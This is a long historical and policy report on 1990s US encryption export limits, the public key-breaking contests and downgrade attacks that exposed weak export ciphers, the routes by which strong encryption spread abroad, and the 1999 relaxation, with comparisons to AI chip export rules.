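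| DROWN, March 2016 | 40-bit keys in SSL 2.0 | 33% of all; 22% of those with trusted certificates | $440 and under 8 hours to decrypt one of 1,000 recorded connections |

### Weak ciphers hidden in radios and phones

Netscape published its specification, so anyone could see that an export key had only 40 secret bits. Two European radio standards used ciphers that their designers kept secret, and users did not know how weak the ciphers were.

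GEA-1 encrypted mobile internet traffic on GPRS, the data service of second-generation phone networks. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) developed it in the late 1990s with a nominal 64-bit key. In 2021, Christof Beierle, Gregor Leander and colleagues found that it offered only 40 bits of security. The cipher loads its key into three registers. Two of them together should have had 2⁶⁴ possible starting states, but the loading procedure could produce only 2⁴⁰. The researchers concluded that this was very unlikely to have happened by chance. They also found GEA-1 in recent phones, although the standards had barred phone makers from including it since 2013.

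TEA1 is one of the original ciphers for TETRA, a radio standard used by emergency services, transport companies and operators of infrastructure such as power grids. In 2023 the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue disclosed that TEA1 reduces its 80-bit key to 32 bits before encryption, which leaves few enough possible keys for an ordinary computer to search in minutes.

| Cipher | Nominal key length | Effective key length |
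|---|---|---|
| RC4 in SSL export suites | 128 bits | 40 bits |
| DES with CDMF | 56 bits | 40 bits |
| GEA-1 | 64 bits | 40 bits |
| TEA1 | 80 bits | 32 bits |

Export rules explain GEA-1's weakness fairly well. The cipher was required to be generally exportable under the restrictions of the time, and ETSI confirmed after the 2021 analysis that those restrictions had limited its strength. European governments had their own export controls, so the restrictions were not only American. ETSI gave a similar explanation for TEA1 and rejected the word "backdoor". Export rules explain TEA1 less well, because its effective key length of 32 bits is well below even the 40 bits that the United States allowed for mass-market software. They also don't explain why users had to learn the effective key length from outside researchers. Secrecy probably made both weaknesses last longer, since a buyer who believes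 that a radio has an 80-bit key has little reason to replace it.

### How much of the harm came from the export rules?

Adrian and colleagues conclude from Logjam that governments should not deliberately weaken cryptography, because the added complexity leaves software vulnerable for decades. The designers of the limits expected only the NSA to be able to break a 512-bit key. By 2015 a university team could do it with rented computers, and software that still accepted such keys was open to attack. *Attack of the week* applies the same argument to proposals for giving governments access to encrypted messages.

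The three attacks support this argument, but they do not show that the export rules caused all of the damage. TLS software also had dangerous errors unrelated to exports. Beurdouche and colleagues found that some Java programs let an attacker impersonate any website by leaving out most of the handshake. Encryption also weakens with age, even when it was not limited for export. In 2015 nearly 18 per cent of popular HTTPS sites used the same 1,024-bit prime by default, and Adrian and colleagues judged that a government could plausibly afford to break it.

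The limits made the problem worse in two ways. They put keys into the protocol that were weak from the start, and ordinary attackers could break these long before they could break 1,024-bit keys. They also required servers to support two levels of security, and the FREAK and Logjam attacks both depend on confusing the two.

Any losses are harder to estimate. The discoverers of DROWN had no reason to believe that attackers had used it before publication, and for all three attacks researchers measured the number of vulnerable servers, not victims. Many operators fixed their systems once they knew, and by 2019 only about 1.2 per cent of HTTPS servers were still vulnerable to DROWN. The best-documented consequences are therefore the long exposure and the large, hurried repair that followed.

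### Does the same harm arise with chips?

An export-grade key harms its user by letting someone else read the user's messages. Most chip rules don't create this risk. A chip designed to fall below a US cutoff does the same calculations as a faster one but needs more time and electricity, and it gives no outsider access to the buyer's data.

AI chips have no obvious equivalent of a downgrade attack. FREAK worked because a server that could use strong encryption would also agree to use weak encryption, and its owner saw no sign of the change. In a data centre that mixes fast and slow chips, the slow ones may hold up a shared job, but the operator can measure the delay and remove them. Slow chips are also less likely than export cipher suites to stay in use after a cutoff rises, because they take up space and power that newer chips would use better. Leaving an export cipher suite switched on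 required nothing of a server's owner, which is largely why so many did.

The comparison with the encryption limits is closer when a rule changes a chip's security functions. Total processing performance measures only arithmetic, so the current cutoffs give manufacturers no reason to remove protections such as memory encryption. A location-verification requirement, however, would probably add firmware to answer queries and a secret key to sign the answers. An error in that firmware could let an attacker into an otherwise secure chip. A company could avoid this risk by choosing periodic audits instead, if Congress adopts the version of the Chip Security Act that allows them.

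The browser attacks suggest precautions for functions built into chips. Logjam took little computation per server because thousands of servers shared one prime, and a verification scheme would have a similar weakness if many chips shared one secret key. FREAK relied on code that browsers no longer needed but still contained, so a chip maker could plan from the start how to remove or permanently disable a verification function if the law stops requiring it. The chip maker would have an advantage over the web's engineers in 2015 because it usually controls the firmware for all of its chips, but owners could still block an update by keeping their chips offline or refusing to install it.

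## How quickly did the permitted keys become breakable?

Export-grade keys were weak long before researchers found them on modern servers. In August 1995, three years after the 40-bit agreement, a French researcher broke a 40-bit key in eight days on borrowed workstations. In January 1999, volunteers and one purpose-built machine found a 56-bit key in less than a day.

### Breaking 40 bits with idle computers

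In July 1995 Hal Finney, a contributor to the Cypherpunks cryptography and privacy mailing list, published the recorded traffic of an encrypted session with Netscape's server and challenged readers to decrypt it. The session used the export version of SSL, so only 40 bits of its key were secret.

Damien Doligez, of the French computing institute INRIA, wrote a program that divided the possible keys among about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers at INRIA and two French universities. Most of the machines' usual users were on holiday. His announcement, which That Whispering Wolf (1995) forwarded to a security mailing list as *SSL message broken*, gives an average speed of 850,000 keys per second. He found the key, which decrypted an order form, in eight days after trying a little more than half of the possibilities. Another team had found the same key about two hours earlier.

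Netscape maintained that decrypting one session would cost at least $10,000 in computing time. A computer maker, Integrated Computing Engines, soon put the figure at $584 in a press release that Golombek (1996) posted as *Single computer breaks 40-bit RC4 in under 8 days*. A student had adapted Doligez's program to run on one of the firm's $83,000 graphics computers, which took 7.7 days on average to find a key. The firm calculated the cost by spreading the purchase price over three years and counting 7.7 days of use. It was promoting its own product, and its estimate left out electricity and labour and assumed that the computer would be in constant use.

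RSA Data Security, the company behind RC2 and RC4, opened a series of key-breaking contests on 28 January 1997. In *Last nail for US crypto export policy?*, Ian Goldberg (1997) announced that he had won the 40-bit contest in just under three and a half hours. Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, had used about 250 idle university computers to test 100 billion keys per hour, about 33 times Doligez's speed. Part of the gain probably came from attacking a different cipher, because Doligez had to break RC4, which needs a long setup for every key.

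The 48-bit contest lasted thirteen days. The winners used more than 5,000 computers according to their press release, which Chislenko (1997) circulated as *48 bit challenge broken*, or more than 3,500 according to RSA Data Security (1997). RSA put the winners' peak speed at 1.5 trillion keys per hour, enough to try every 40-bit key in about 45 minutes.

### What each budget could buy

These searches used general-purpose computers, which are inefficient at testing keys. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and five colleagues, 1996) estimated what attackers could do with better hardware. The Business Software Alliance, an industry body, supported the work.

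The paper covers two kinds of chip. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is an off-the-shelf chip that the buyer configures for a task. A $200 FPGA could test 30 million DES keys per second, about a thousand times as many as a PC. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is designed for a single task and costs far more to develop, but an ASIC that cost $10 in quantity could test 200 million keys per second. The table gives the paper's estimates of the average time to find a key and the shortest key that would protect against each attacker in late 1995.

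| Attacker | Budget | Hardware | 40-bit key | 56-bit key | Length needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker | Tiny | Idle computers | 1 week | Infeasible | 45 bits |
| Hacker | $400 | FPGA | 5 hours | 38 years | 50 bits |
| Small business | $10,000 | FPGA | 12 minutes | 556 days | 55 bits |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | FPGA | 24 seconds | 19 days | 60 bits |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | ASIC | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours | 60 bits |
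| Big company | $10 million | FPGA | 0.7 seconds | 13 hours | 70 bits |
| Big company | $10 million | ASIC | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes | 70 bits |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | ASIC | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds | 75 bits |

Blaze and colleagues recommended keys of at least 75 bits for data that needed protection at the time, and 90 bits for new systems whose data should stay secret for 20 years. Like the National Research Council, they assumed that the computing power available for a given price doubles every 18 months. At that rate it doubles a little over 13 times in 20 years, so they rounded up and added 14 bits. They saw little reason to use shorter keys, because encrypting with a 128-bit key took hardly more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit key.

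An unsigned paper that circulated in Congress in June 1996, apparently from the NSA, disputed their hardware prices. It put the typical cost of such an ASIC at $1,000 and the cost of developing a first machine at about $10 million. It also argued that heat and the wiring between chips would limit a machine's size. Blaze and Diffie replied that a chip manufacturer had quoted the $10 price, and that chips searching separate ranges of keys do not need to communicate with each other.

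### The first public breaks of DES

In March 1997 William Crowell (1997), the NSA's deputy director, estimated in a *Prepared Statement* to a House subcommittee that Goldberg's 250 workstations would need 41 years on average to find a 56-bit key. The arithmetic was correct, but an attacker could use more than 250 workstations. Crowell argued more broadly that police could not rely on brute-force search and needed key recovery instead. He was plainly right that they could not rely on brute-force search for 128-bit keys.

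A volunteer project called DESCHALL found a 56-bit DES key three months later, on 17 June. Rocke Verser, a contract programmer in Colorado, had written software that collected blocks of keys from a central server and tested them whenever a computer was idle. According to the project's data sheet, which Gering (1997) forwarded with the *DESCHALL Press Release*, about 78,000 computers took part at some point and up to 14,000 on a single day. Together they tested up to 7 billion keys per second, and had tried almost 25 per cent of the keys when an ordinary 90-megahertz PC in Salt Lake City found the right one. US export rules barred the organisers from sending the search program outside the US and Canada, so a rival group in Sweden supplied its own program to the rest of the world.

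People drew opposite conclusions from this result. Robert Litt, a senior Justice Department official, told a Senate subcommittee in 1998 that decrypting one message had taken 14,000 Pentium-level computers four months, and that the FBI had no such resources. Curtin and Dolske, who helped run DESCHALL, stressed in *A Brute Force Search of DES Keyspace* (1998) that the computers had cost the project essentially nothing. They argued that a few people with friends on the internet could now match the resources of several large organisations.

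Another volunteer network, distributed.net, won RSA's next DES contest in February 1998. The network's announcement, *The secret message is* (McNett, 1998), gives the length of the search as 39 days but lists start and end times more than 40 days apart. The volunteers had to try almost 90 per cent of the keys, and their speed peaked at 34 billion keys per second.

### Deep Crack

The cryptographer Whitfield Diffie pointed out that these projects posed a limited threat, because nobody can use tens of thousands of volunteers to read a stolen message in secret. A single machine in one room could do this secretly, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, built one to rebut officials' claims that breaking DES would take months on multimillion-dollar networks of computers.

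The machine was nicknamed Deep Crack after its custom chips, about 1,500 of which were controlled by one PC. Each chip held many copies of a small search circuit, and each circuit tested 2.5 million keys per second. The circuits discarded nearly all the wrong keys, and the PC checked the few that remained.

EFF entered Deep Crack in RSA's next contest on 13 July 1998, and the machine found the key in 56 hours. EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998) gives an average speed of 88 billion keys per second. The search was somewhat lucky, since it ended after only 24.8 per cent of the keys had been tried. The machine's designers expected an average search to take 4.5 days. The budget was about $210,000, with $80,000 for design, integration and testing and $130,000 for materials. Volunteers wrote the software. The core team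 of fewer than ten people, all part-time, finished the project in about eighteen months.

Blaze and colleagues had predicted that a $300,000 ASIC machine would find a DES key in three hours. EFF's Deep Crack did roughly one twenty-fifth as much searching per dollar as they predicted, but a 25-fold error in cost amounts to less than five bits of key length. The unsigned paper's estimate of $10 million for development was much further from what EFF paid. EFF also published the full design, so the next builder could skip most of the development work.

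On 19 January 1999, nineteen days after the US relaxation for 56-bit products took effect, EFF (1999) announced that Deep Crack and nearly 100,000 PCs on distributed.net had found another DES key in 22 hours and 15 minutes. By the end, they were testing 245 billion keys per second. Tech Monitor noted that they, too, were lucky, because they found the key after searching only 24 per cent of the possible keys.

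Because luck affected the search times so much, the table also shows how long each project would have needed to try half of the keys. These figures use the average speed for the first two searches and the highest reported speed for the others.

| Date | Key | Machines | Time taken | Time for half the keys | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1995 | 40 bits | About 120 workstations, a few parallel computers | 8 days | 7.5 days | Idle time |
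| January 1996 | 40 bits | One graphics computer | Under 8 days | 7.7 days | $83,000 to buy; $584 per key by its maker's formula |
| January 1997 | 40 bits | About 250 workstations | Under 3.5 hours | 5.5 hours | Idle time |
| February 1997 | 48 bits | 3,500 to 5,000 computers | 13 days | 4 days | Volunteers |
| June 1997 | 56 bits | 78,000 computers in all | 4 months from the project's announcement | 60 days | Volunteers |
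| February 1998 | 56 bits | distributed.net | 39 days | 12 days | Volunteers |
| July 1998 | 56 bits | Deep Crack | 56 hours | 4.5 days | About $210,000 |
| January 1999 | 56 bits | Deep Crack and nearly 100,000 PCs | 22 hours 15 minutes | 41 hours | Deep Crack plus volunteers |

### How fast a key ages

If the cost of computing halves every 18 months, a key loses one bit of protection against an attacker with a fixed budget in that time. A 56-bit key is 16 bits longer than a 40-bit key, so it would take 16 × 1.5 = 24 years to become as cheap to break as the 40-bit key was at the start.

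A 56-bit key stops being safe long before it becomes as weak as a 40-bit key was at the start. In late 1995 the small business in the estimates above could find a 40-bit key in 12 minutes, and it would have had to wait until about 2019 to find a 56-bit key as quickly. But Blaze and colleagues calculated that after ten years the same $10,000 would be enough to find a 56-bit key in under a week. They were nearly right, since in 2006 European researchers described a machine with 120 FPGAs that cost less than $10,000 and found a DES key in just under nine days on average. The drop from 556 days to nine in about ten years is equivalent to roughly one bit of key length every 20 months.

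The public demonstrations improved much faster than this because the attackers' resources also grew. Deep Crack in 1998 tested about 109,000 times as many keys per second as Doligez's network had in 1995, a gain of nearly 17 bits in three years. Cheaper computing accounts for about two of those bits. The rest came mainly from custom chips and a larger budget, though the two searches were also against different ciphers. By the 1996 estimates, switching from PCs to FPGAs gave an attacker about 10,000 times as many trial keys per dollar, a gain of 13 bits, which would otherwise take 20 years of falling prices.

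DES was also old by the time the government freed it for export. *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, a later study of how long keys should be, assumes that DES was secure enough for commercial use until 1982. If keys need one more bit every 18 months to keep the same margin, a key would have needed about 67 bits in 1998, more than the 64-bit Wassenaar limit for mass-market products. Volunteers found a 64-bit key in 2002, five years after RSA set the challenge. The effort took more than 331,000 participants, as Fisher (2002) reported in *Distributed.Net Team Deciphers Message Encrypted in RC5-64*.

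### Breakable by one agency, safe from everyone else

Doligez ended his 1995 announcement by judging that exportable SSL, which was meant to yield to governments but resist amateurs, "fails on the second count". Any such limit has to meet both requirements. The NSA later called this kind of aim "nobody but us". Buchanan's *Nobody But Us* describes it as the United States trying to block every method of interception except those that only it can use. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, gave the example of a weakness that takes "four acres" of supercomputers to exploit.

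If the estimates by Blaze and colleagues are roughly right, a limit of this kind was still possible in late 1995. A 70-bit key would have kept out a company with $10 million to spend, but an agency with $300 million could have broken it. A 56-bit key would have stopped a small business but not a corporate department, and a 40-bit key was too short to stop even a hacker using idle computers.

A 70-bit limit would have been of little use to an agency that wanted to read large amounts of traffic. Blaze and colleagues found that the cost of breaking a key depends on the type of chip and hardly at all on the attacker's budget. With ASICs, a 56-bit key cost $38 to break whether the attacker spent $300,000 or $300 million, though the larger budget broke more keys per day. At 70 bits, the same calculation gives about $600,000 per key, so an agency spending $300 million could have broken only about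 160 keys a year, enough to read a few selected messages. If keys were short enough for the agency to break thousands of them, a company could also have afforded to break one to read a competitor's message.

The safe range also moved up as prices fell. An agency could still outspend everyone else, but the keys that each could break grew by one bit about every 18 months. The agency's lead over the big company was five bits, so even a limit set at the top of the range would have kept the company out for only about seven and a half years. Raising the limit on schedule would have protected only new messages, because an eavesdropper who had recorded old ones could keep them until their keys became affordable to break.

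## How did strong encryption spread abroad despite the limits?

While researchers were breaking export-grade keys, people outside the United States could already get software with 128-bit keys. Some of it had left the country as files or on paper, and some was written by programmers who had never been subject to American law.

| Route | Example | Position under US export rules |
|---|---|---|
| Posting a program online | PGP, 1991 | Contested; a three-year criminal investigation ended without charges |
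| Printing source code and scanning it abroad | PGP 5.0, 1997 | Legal, because the 1996 rule exempted printed code |
| Altering an exported program abroad | Fortify, 1997 | No strong encryption left the United States |
| Writing the software abroad | SSLeay and SSH, from 1995 | Outside the rules if no American helped |
| Selling foreign-made software under an American name | Sun and Elvis+, 1997; RSA in Australia, 1999 | Legal only without unlicensed American technical help |

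### Programs posted online

Philip Zimmermann, an American software engineer, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. On 5 June 1991 he sent the first version to two friends (Zimmermann, 2001, *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary*). One, Allan Hoeltje, posted it to Peacenet, an internet provider for grassroots political groups with users worldwide. The other, Kelly Goen, uploaded it to many American bulletin boards and to Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups. At Zimmermann's request, Goen marked the Usenet posting "US only", but the label could not stop anyone from copying the file.

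Volunteer engineers improved PGP and released version 2.0 in ten foreign languages in September 1992 (Zimmermann, 2021, *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*). PGP encrypted messages with IDEA, a 128-bit cipher developed in Switzerland, so foreigners already had the cipher that the export rules were meant to keep from them.

The US Customs Service investigated how PGP had left the country. In October 1993 Zimmermann told a House subcommittee that he was a target of the investigation (Zimmermann (1993), in *Testimony of Philip Zimmermann*). Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without giving a reason. Arthur, reporting the decision in The Independent, wrote that unlicensed export carried a maximum sentence of 51 months in prison. Because prosecutors never charged anyone, no court decided whether Zimmermann had exported PGP by giving it to friends who put it online.

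The Commerce Department's December 1996 rule made clear that posting encryption software on the internet counted as an export unless the site took adequate precautions against foreign downloads. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which distributed PGP free to Americans, tried to block downloads from other countries. But copies of version 5 were on a Dutch server within weeks of its 1997 release, according to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*.

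Officials later let Microsoft and Netscape offer 128-bit browser upgrades online to users who declared they lived in the United States or Canada. A Netscape manager admitted in Computerworld New Zealand's *netscape offers added security browser* that anyone could lie about this. The arrangement shifted the legal risk to the person downloading the file but did little to keep the file in North America.

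### Source code printed as a book

In 1995 MIT Press published the complete source code of PGP as a book, in a typeface that scanning software could read easily. In the preface, Zimmermann (1995) conceded that the book was mostly "boring source code" and said it was printed for reasons of civil liberties. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, suggest that the book helps explain why prosecutors gave up pursuing Zimmermann. The government never challenged the publisher's implicit claim that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered even a book that a computer could read.

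The book's foreword warned that it might not be exportable, because the State Department had not ruled on it. Distributors sold it abroad anyway, according to *new source of PGP sourcecode* (Hortmann, 1995), a message from a mathematician in Bremen who was rebuilding PGP 2.6.1 from the book. Under the December 1996 rule, printed source code was not subject to export control, though the same code on a disk was. The Commerce Department reserved the option of controlling printed code that a computer could scan.

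PGP's publishers relied on that exemption for version 5.0. In June 1997 Zimmermann's company published the source code in 12 volumes totalling about 6,000 pages, and its licence cited the relevant section of the regulations (Pretty Good Privacy, Inc.). Activists including Ståle Schumacher, who ran an international PGP website from Norway, bought the books, took them to Norway and scanned them.

Scanning software misreads characters, and a single wrong character can stop a program from working. The activists used an error-correcting code for each page, which let a computer find and repair many of the mistakes. In a mailing-list message, Lucky Green (1997) passed on their appeal for proofreaders outside the United States to check 100 pages each. About 80 people helped, and the corrected source code compiled into a working program by mid-August, according to *Text Formatting in Literary Works*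 (Antonomasia, 1997). For version 5.5, Schumacher and Teun Nijssen did all the scanning and proofreading themselves, and much faster (Camphausen, 1998, *Surprisingly fast PGP5.5(i) scanning and proofreading*).

Private users gained little from the scanning because version 5 was already on a Dutch server. The main benefit was a copy with a lawful origin, which cautious foreign companies could use and developers could build on openly.

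The government defended in court the distinction between code on paper and code on disk. Philip Karn, an engineer at Qualcomm, asked to export a disk containing source code printed in *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook sold around the world. The State Department refused. Karn sued, and a federal judge ruled that courts could not review the department's licensing decision and that the control did not violate free speech (Altman and McGlone). A California court took a different view of source code in a case brought by the student Daniel Bernstein. Meanwhile, Karn told Congress in *Prepared Statement of Philip R. Karn, Jr* (1997) that anyone could download the code on his disk from a site in Italy.

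### Restoring full strength to an exported browser

Because Netscape's export browser already contained full-strength ciphers, a foreign user lacked only the longer secret keys. Farrell McKay, a programmer in Sydney, wrote a free program to restore them. According to McKay (1997), in *Fortify for Netscape*, it worked as follows:

1. It identified the exact version of the browser from the file's size and a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents.
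2. It checked that it could make its changes without error, and offered to save a copy of the original.
3. It altered the browser file in a small number of places so that the browser generated keys with 128 secret bits.

The browser then used 128-bit encryption with any server that supported it. Netscape's newer version 4 allowed this only with servers that held the special bank certificates, and Fortify removed that restriction as well. Users could reverse the change by running the program again.

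The 1992 criteria had required vendors to prevent users or other programs from altering the key length. The Fortify patch showed how hard this was once users had the program file, since anyone with enough skill could study and change it. American officials also had no strong product to stop at the border, because the browser had left the country legally with 40-bit keys and the patch came from Australia.

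Foreign companies sold banks a similar fix that left the browser unchanged. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British firm, sold WebSecure, which sent a browser's traffic through a separate Java program that used 128-bit encryption.

### Software written abroad

Anyone who knew how an encryption system worked could write a new version of it. Eric Young, an Australian programmer, wrote a free SSL library called SSLeay. Netscape had published the SSL specification, so Young could make his software work with Netscape's browsers without using the company's code. Website operators abroad combined SSLeay with the free Apache web server to offer full-strength encryption. In 1998, other developers continued the library as OpenSSL.

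Tatu Ylönen of Finland had similar success with Secure Shell (SSH), a program for controlling a distant computer over an encrypted connection. It offered triple-DES, and Ylönen published the source code online. Karn called it a de facto standard after only two years. Ylönen could not count the copies, but he estimated that SSH had between several hundred thousand and perhaps a million users.

The US government could not require licenses for work that Australians or Finns did in their own countries. It could only restrict the help Americans gave them, as the 1996 rule did, and ask other governments to impose controls, as it did in the Wassenaar negotiations.

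### American companies with foreign developers

American companies could pay foreign programmers to write strong encryption software, then sell it from abroad. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a survey from George Washington University, lists PGP, RSA and Sun among the companies that bought foreign expertise and kept it abroad, which let them ship products from countries with looser controls.

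Sun Microsystems, a computer maker, announced in May 1997 that it would sell encryption software developed by Elvis+, a Russian company in which it owned a stake. The Commerce Department looked into whether Sun had given Elvis+ technical help, which would have required a licence. RSA announced a partnership with the Chinese government in 1996 to fund new encryption software by Chinese government scientists. In January 1999 it opened an Australian subsidiary and hired Young and Tim Hudson, the main developers of SSLeay.

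The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of its policy review, lists other apparently legal methods. An American firm could sell a foreign firm the source code of a program without encryption, and the foreign firm would add encryption and resell the program. A foreign company could also buy an American firm that already had products with strong encryption, and the US government generally didn't try to recover those products. These methods suited companies with money and lawyers better than small vendors.

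### Counting the foreign supply

Critics argued that the limits cost American companies sales without keeping strong encryption from anyone. Their argument depended on foreign availability, which officials did not have to consider for encryption. The PROTECT Act, a 1999 Senate bill, would have made it decisive by allowing immediate exports of strong products whenever foreign products were equally strong (U.S. Senate).

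In late 1994, the national security adviser ordered a government study of the market for encryption software. The Commerce Department and the NSA finished it in July 1995 and published a declassified version in January 1996. Reinsch (1996) described the study's method to a Senate committee in *New Directions in Commercial Encryption Policy*. Commercial officers at 31 US embassies reported on local demand and the American share of the market. The NSA tested 28 foreign programs that the government had managed to buy. Commerce sent a questionnaire to about 200 firms, but only 36 replied, so the study's evidence on lost sales was thin.

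Officials found that American companies made the overwhelming majority of general-purpose programs with encryption, such as word processors and databases. Most of these used keys of 40 bits or fewer. Buyers chose these programs for their main functions, so the limits had not yet affected sales much. Specialised security products faced more foreign competition, notably from Britain, Germany and Israel, and many American makers of these products could sell only at home. The officials also found that every major producing country controlled encryption exports to some extent.

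Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, had kept a list of encryption products since April 1993. By December 1997 it had found 656 foreign products from 29 countries and 963 American ones. Hoffman and colleagues updated the foreign list in 1999 by posting requests on mailing lists, searching the web and reading trade publications. In three weeks they found another 149 products, bringing the foreign total to 805 from 35 countries. Britain had the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104.

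At least 167 of the 805 products, about a fifth, used ciphers that the survey classed as strong, such as triple-DES and IDEA. Many of the others used 56-bit DES. The survey counted 512 foreign companies in at least 67 countries, but that figure includes distributors that made no encryption products.

### How good were the products, and who used them?

The NSA found that some of the 28 programs were less secure than their makers advertised. The National Research Council examined brochures and manuals from the Trusted Information Systems list and found many unsound designs. A British product accepted one-character keys, and an Israeli one had a "super-password" supplied by the vendor.

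A Danish product built its DES keys from eight typed characters. If a user typed only lower-case letters, there were 26⁸ possible keys, or about 209 billion, compared with 1.1 trillion for a 40-bit cipher. A customer who bought this product to avoid weak American encryption could therefore end up with weaker encryption.

Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign and American products to be of comparable quality on average, based on products bought or downloaded over the life of the survey, but they reported no test results. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry coalition that campaigned against the limits, paid for part of the work, and two of the five authors worked for Network Associates, which owned PGP by then. The earlier list rested mostly on brochures, and in 1996 its compilers had been able to obtain fewer than 10 per cent of the listed products.

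The National Research Council had no reason to think that American stand-alone security products were better on average than foreign ones. It cited an amateur reviewer who had opened protected files from four of eight popular American programs in under two hours. Poor quality was therefore a weak reason to dismiss the foreign supply. Ordinary customers could rarely tell a good product from a bad one, and the Commerce and NSA study found that buyers sometimes chose a foreign program because it was labeled as using DES.

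The surveys counted products rather than users, so it is harder to tell how many people used the products. A little-known file-locking program counted as one entry, and so did the firewall from Check Point, an Israeli company with 23 per cent of the world firewall market in 1997. The Commerce and NSA study found no foreign general-purpose software with encryption. The National Research Council concluded that the limits had slowed the use of encryption worldwide, because foreign vendors had not filled the gap. But few Americans used encryption either, although they could buy it freely, so lack of interest probably explained part of the low use abroad.

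Altman and McGlone also report the objection that the government study neglected the advantage of being first in a new market. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, fits this argument. It entered internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. By 1998 it had half of the European internet banking market, according to a US advisory committee that Hoffman and colleagues quote, while encryption brought in a tenth or less of its revenue. American companies had lost sales of banking software, which a count of encryption products would not show.

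### Why one copy was enough

Each route needed to succeed only once, because a computer can copy software exactly at almost no cost. The hundred-thousandth copy of PGP encrypted messages as well as the first, and each recipient could make copies for others. Stopping 99 of 100 attempts to export a program would therefore have delayed its spread but not reduced the eventual supply. The National Research Council said that the countries of greatest interest to American intelligence were also among the least likely to respect software copyright.

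Source code was even more useful because foreign programmers could adapt it to new computers and fix its bugs. Without it, smuggled software becomes outdated when its users cannot get new versions. In the council's view, encryption hardware was easier to control, and officials could treat it much like traditional munitions. Someone had to make and ship each additional device, just as smugglers of AI chips have to move each chip.

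Free copying made strong encryption available, but most users relied on whatever came with their browser or office software, and large companies wanted a vendor that would support the product. This mattered to the NSA because an interception system must select which messages to record within a fraction of a second. Diffie and Landau explain that encryption itself marks a message as interesting when few people use it, but when many do, even weakly encrypted traffic can fill the interceptor's disks. Limits on popular American products could therefore still help the NSA years after PGP had spread around the world.

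## Why were the limits given up, and what had they achieved?

On 16 September 1999 the Clinton administration announced that it would stop using key length to decide which products companies could export. The new rule took effect on 14 January 2000.

### What companies could export

The White House fact sheet *Administration Updates Encryption Export Policy* (1999) set out the terms. After one technical review, a company could export a product with keys of any length to businesses, individuals and other non-government buyers without a licence. It could also export "retail" products, roughly those made for shops and individual users, to foreign governments. The seven countries excluded in 1998 remained excluded.

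Officials had promised the regulations by 15 December. Companies, privacy groups and internet advocates criticised a draft, and the administration broadened it before publishing, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS). The table shows the main categories in the final version.

| Product | Non-government buyers | Foreign governments | Step before export |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 56 bits, or mass-market up to 64 bits | No licence | No licence | One review |
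| Retail, any key length | No licence | No licence | One review |
| Other products, any key length | No licence | Licence | One review |
| Freely published source code | No licence | No licence | Notice to BXA |

For the review, a vendor sent the Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) a technical description and could start shipping to non-government buyers 30 days later unless BXA told it to wait. BXA's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) states that the purpose was to classify products, not "to delay or deny a proposed transaction". The most important question was whether a product counted as retail, which depended on how the vendor sold it, how many copies it sold, whether buyers could modify it and how much support they needed. To lengthen the keys in a product BXA had already classified, the vendor only had to certify in a letter that nothing else about the encryption had changed.

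Programmers gained the most from the changes made after September. Those who posted their freely available source code online now only had to email BXA the web address or a copy, and they no longer had to block foreign downloads. The USIS Washington File's *Clinton Administration Streamlines Encryption Rules* (2000) reprints Commerce's statement that this went further than the September plan.

Licensing now depended more on who the customer was than on key length. Foreign governments still needed a licence for non-retail products, and an internet provider needed one to run a private network for a government agency. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999), a reporter asked why. Commerce Secretary William Daley cited foreign policy, and Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre added, "Because we insisted on it." Diffie and Landau point out that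 the retail category also excluded products for protecting large communications networks, and that national networks are the main target of American communications intelligence.

### The official explanation

Four cabinet-level officials gave the administration's reasons in a report to the president, *Preserving America's Privacy and Security in the Next Century* (Cohen, Reno and colleagues, 1999). They wrote that electronic commerce needed strong encryption, that foreign products were becoming more sophisticated, and that software now reached customers by more routes. They also wrote that the Defense Department, which had run largely its own communications systems twenty years earlier, now sent 95 per cent of its communications over public circuits or with commercial products. If American companies built weak encryption into those products to satisfy the export rules, the military had to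 use it or pay for custom equipment.

Hamre denied that the White House had sacrificed national security to please the technology industry. He said the defence and intelligence agencies had written the first draft of the new policy. In his view the old rules, which varied by country, industry and key length, had become so complicated that they caused mistakes and created security risks. He would not call the change a relaxation. Attorney General Janet Reno also answered "No" when a reporter asked whether it was one, although her prepared statement a few minutes earlier had said that the announcement "substantially relaxes export controls".

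Diffie and Landau, who worked for Sun Microsystems, a company with an interest in looser rules, called the same decision a capitulation. But they agree with the officials about the Pentagon's role. They argue that the armed forces wanted to save money by buying commercial products, and that manufacturers would put strong encryption in their domestic products only if they could export it too. Since both sides give this reason, it is one of the better-supported explanations.

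### Lost sales and who counted them

Companies had complained for years that the limits cost them business. More than 100 businesses and associations, including Intel, Microsoft and Sun, formed the lobbying coalition Americans for Computer Privacy, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. At the September briefing, Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg listed the coalition among the groups the administration had worked with. He also named the Computer Systems Policy Project, a group of large technology companies that had paid for one of the best-known estimates of the cost.

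| Estimate | What it measured | Who produced or sponsored it |
|---|---|---|
| $160 million | Known losses in 1993 | National Computer Security Association survey, cited by the Software Publishers Association |
| $6–9 billion | Company revenue at risk in 1993 | Business Software Alliance |
| $3–6 billion | Sales of encryption products at risk in 2000 | Computer Systems Policy Project |
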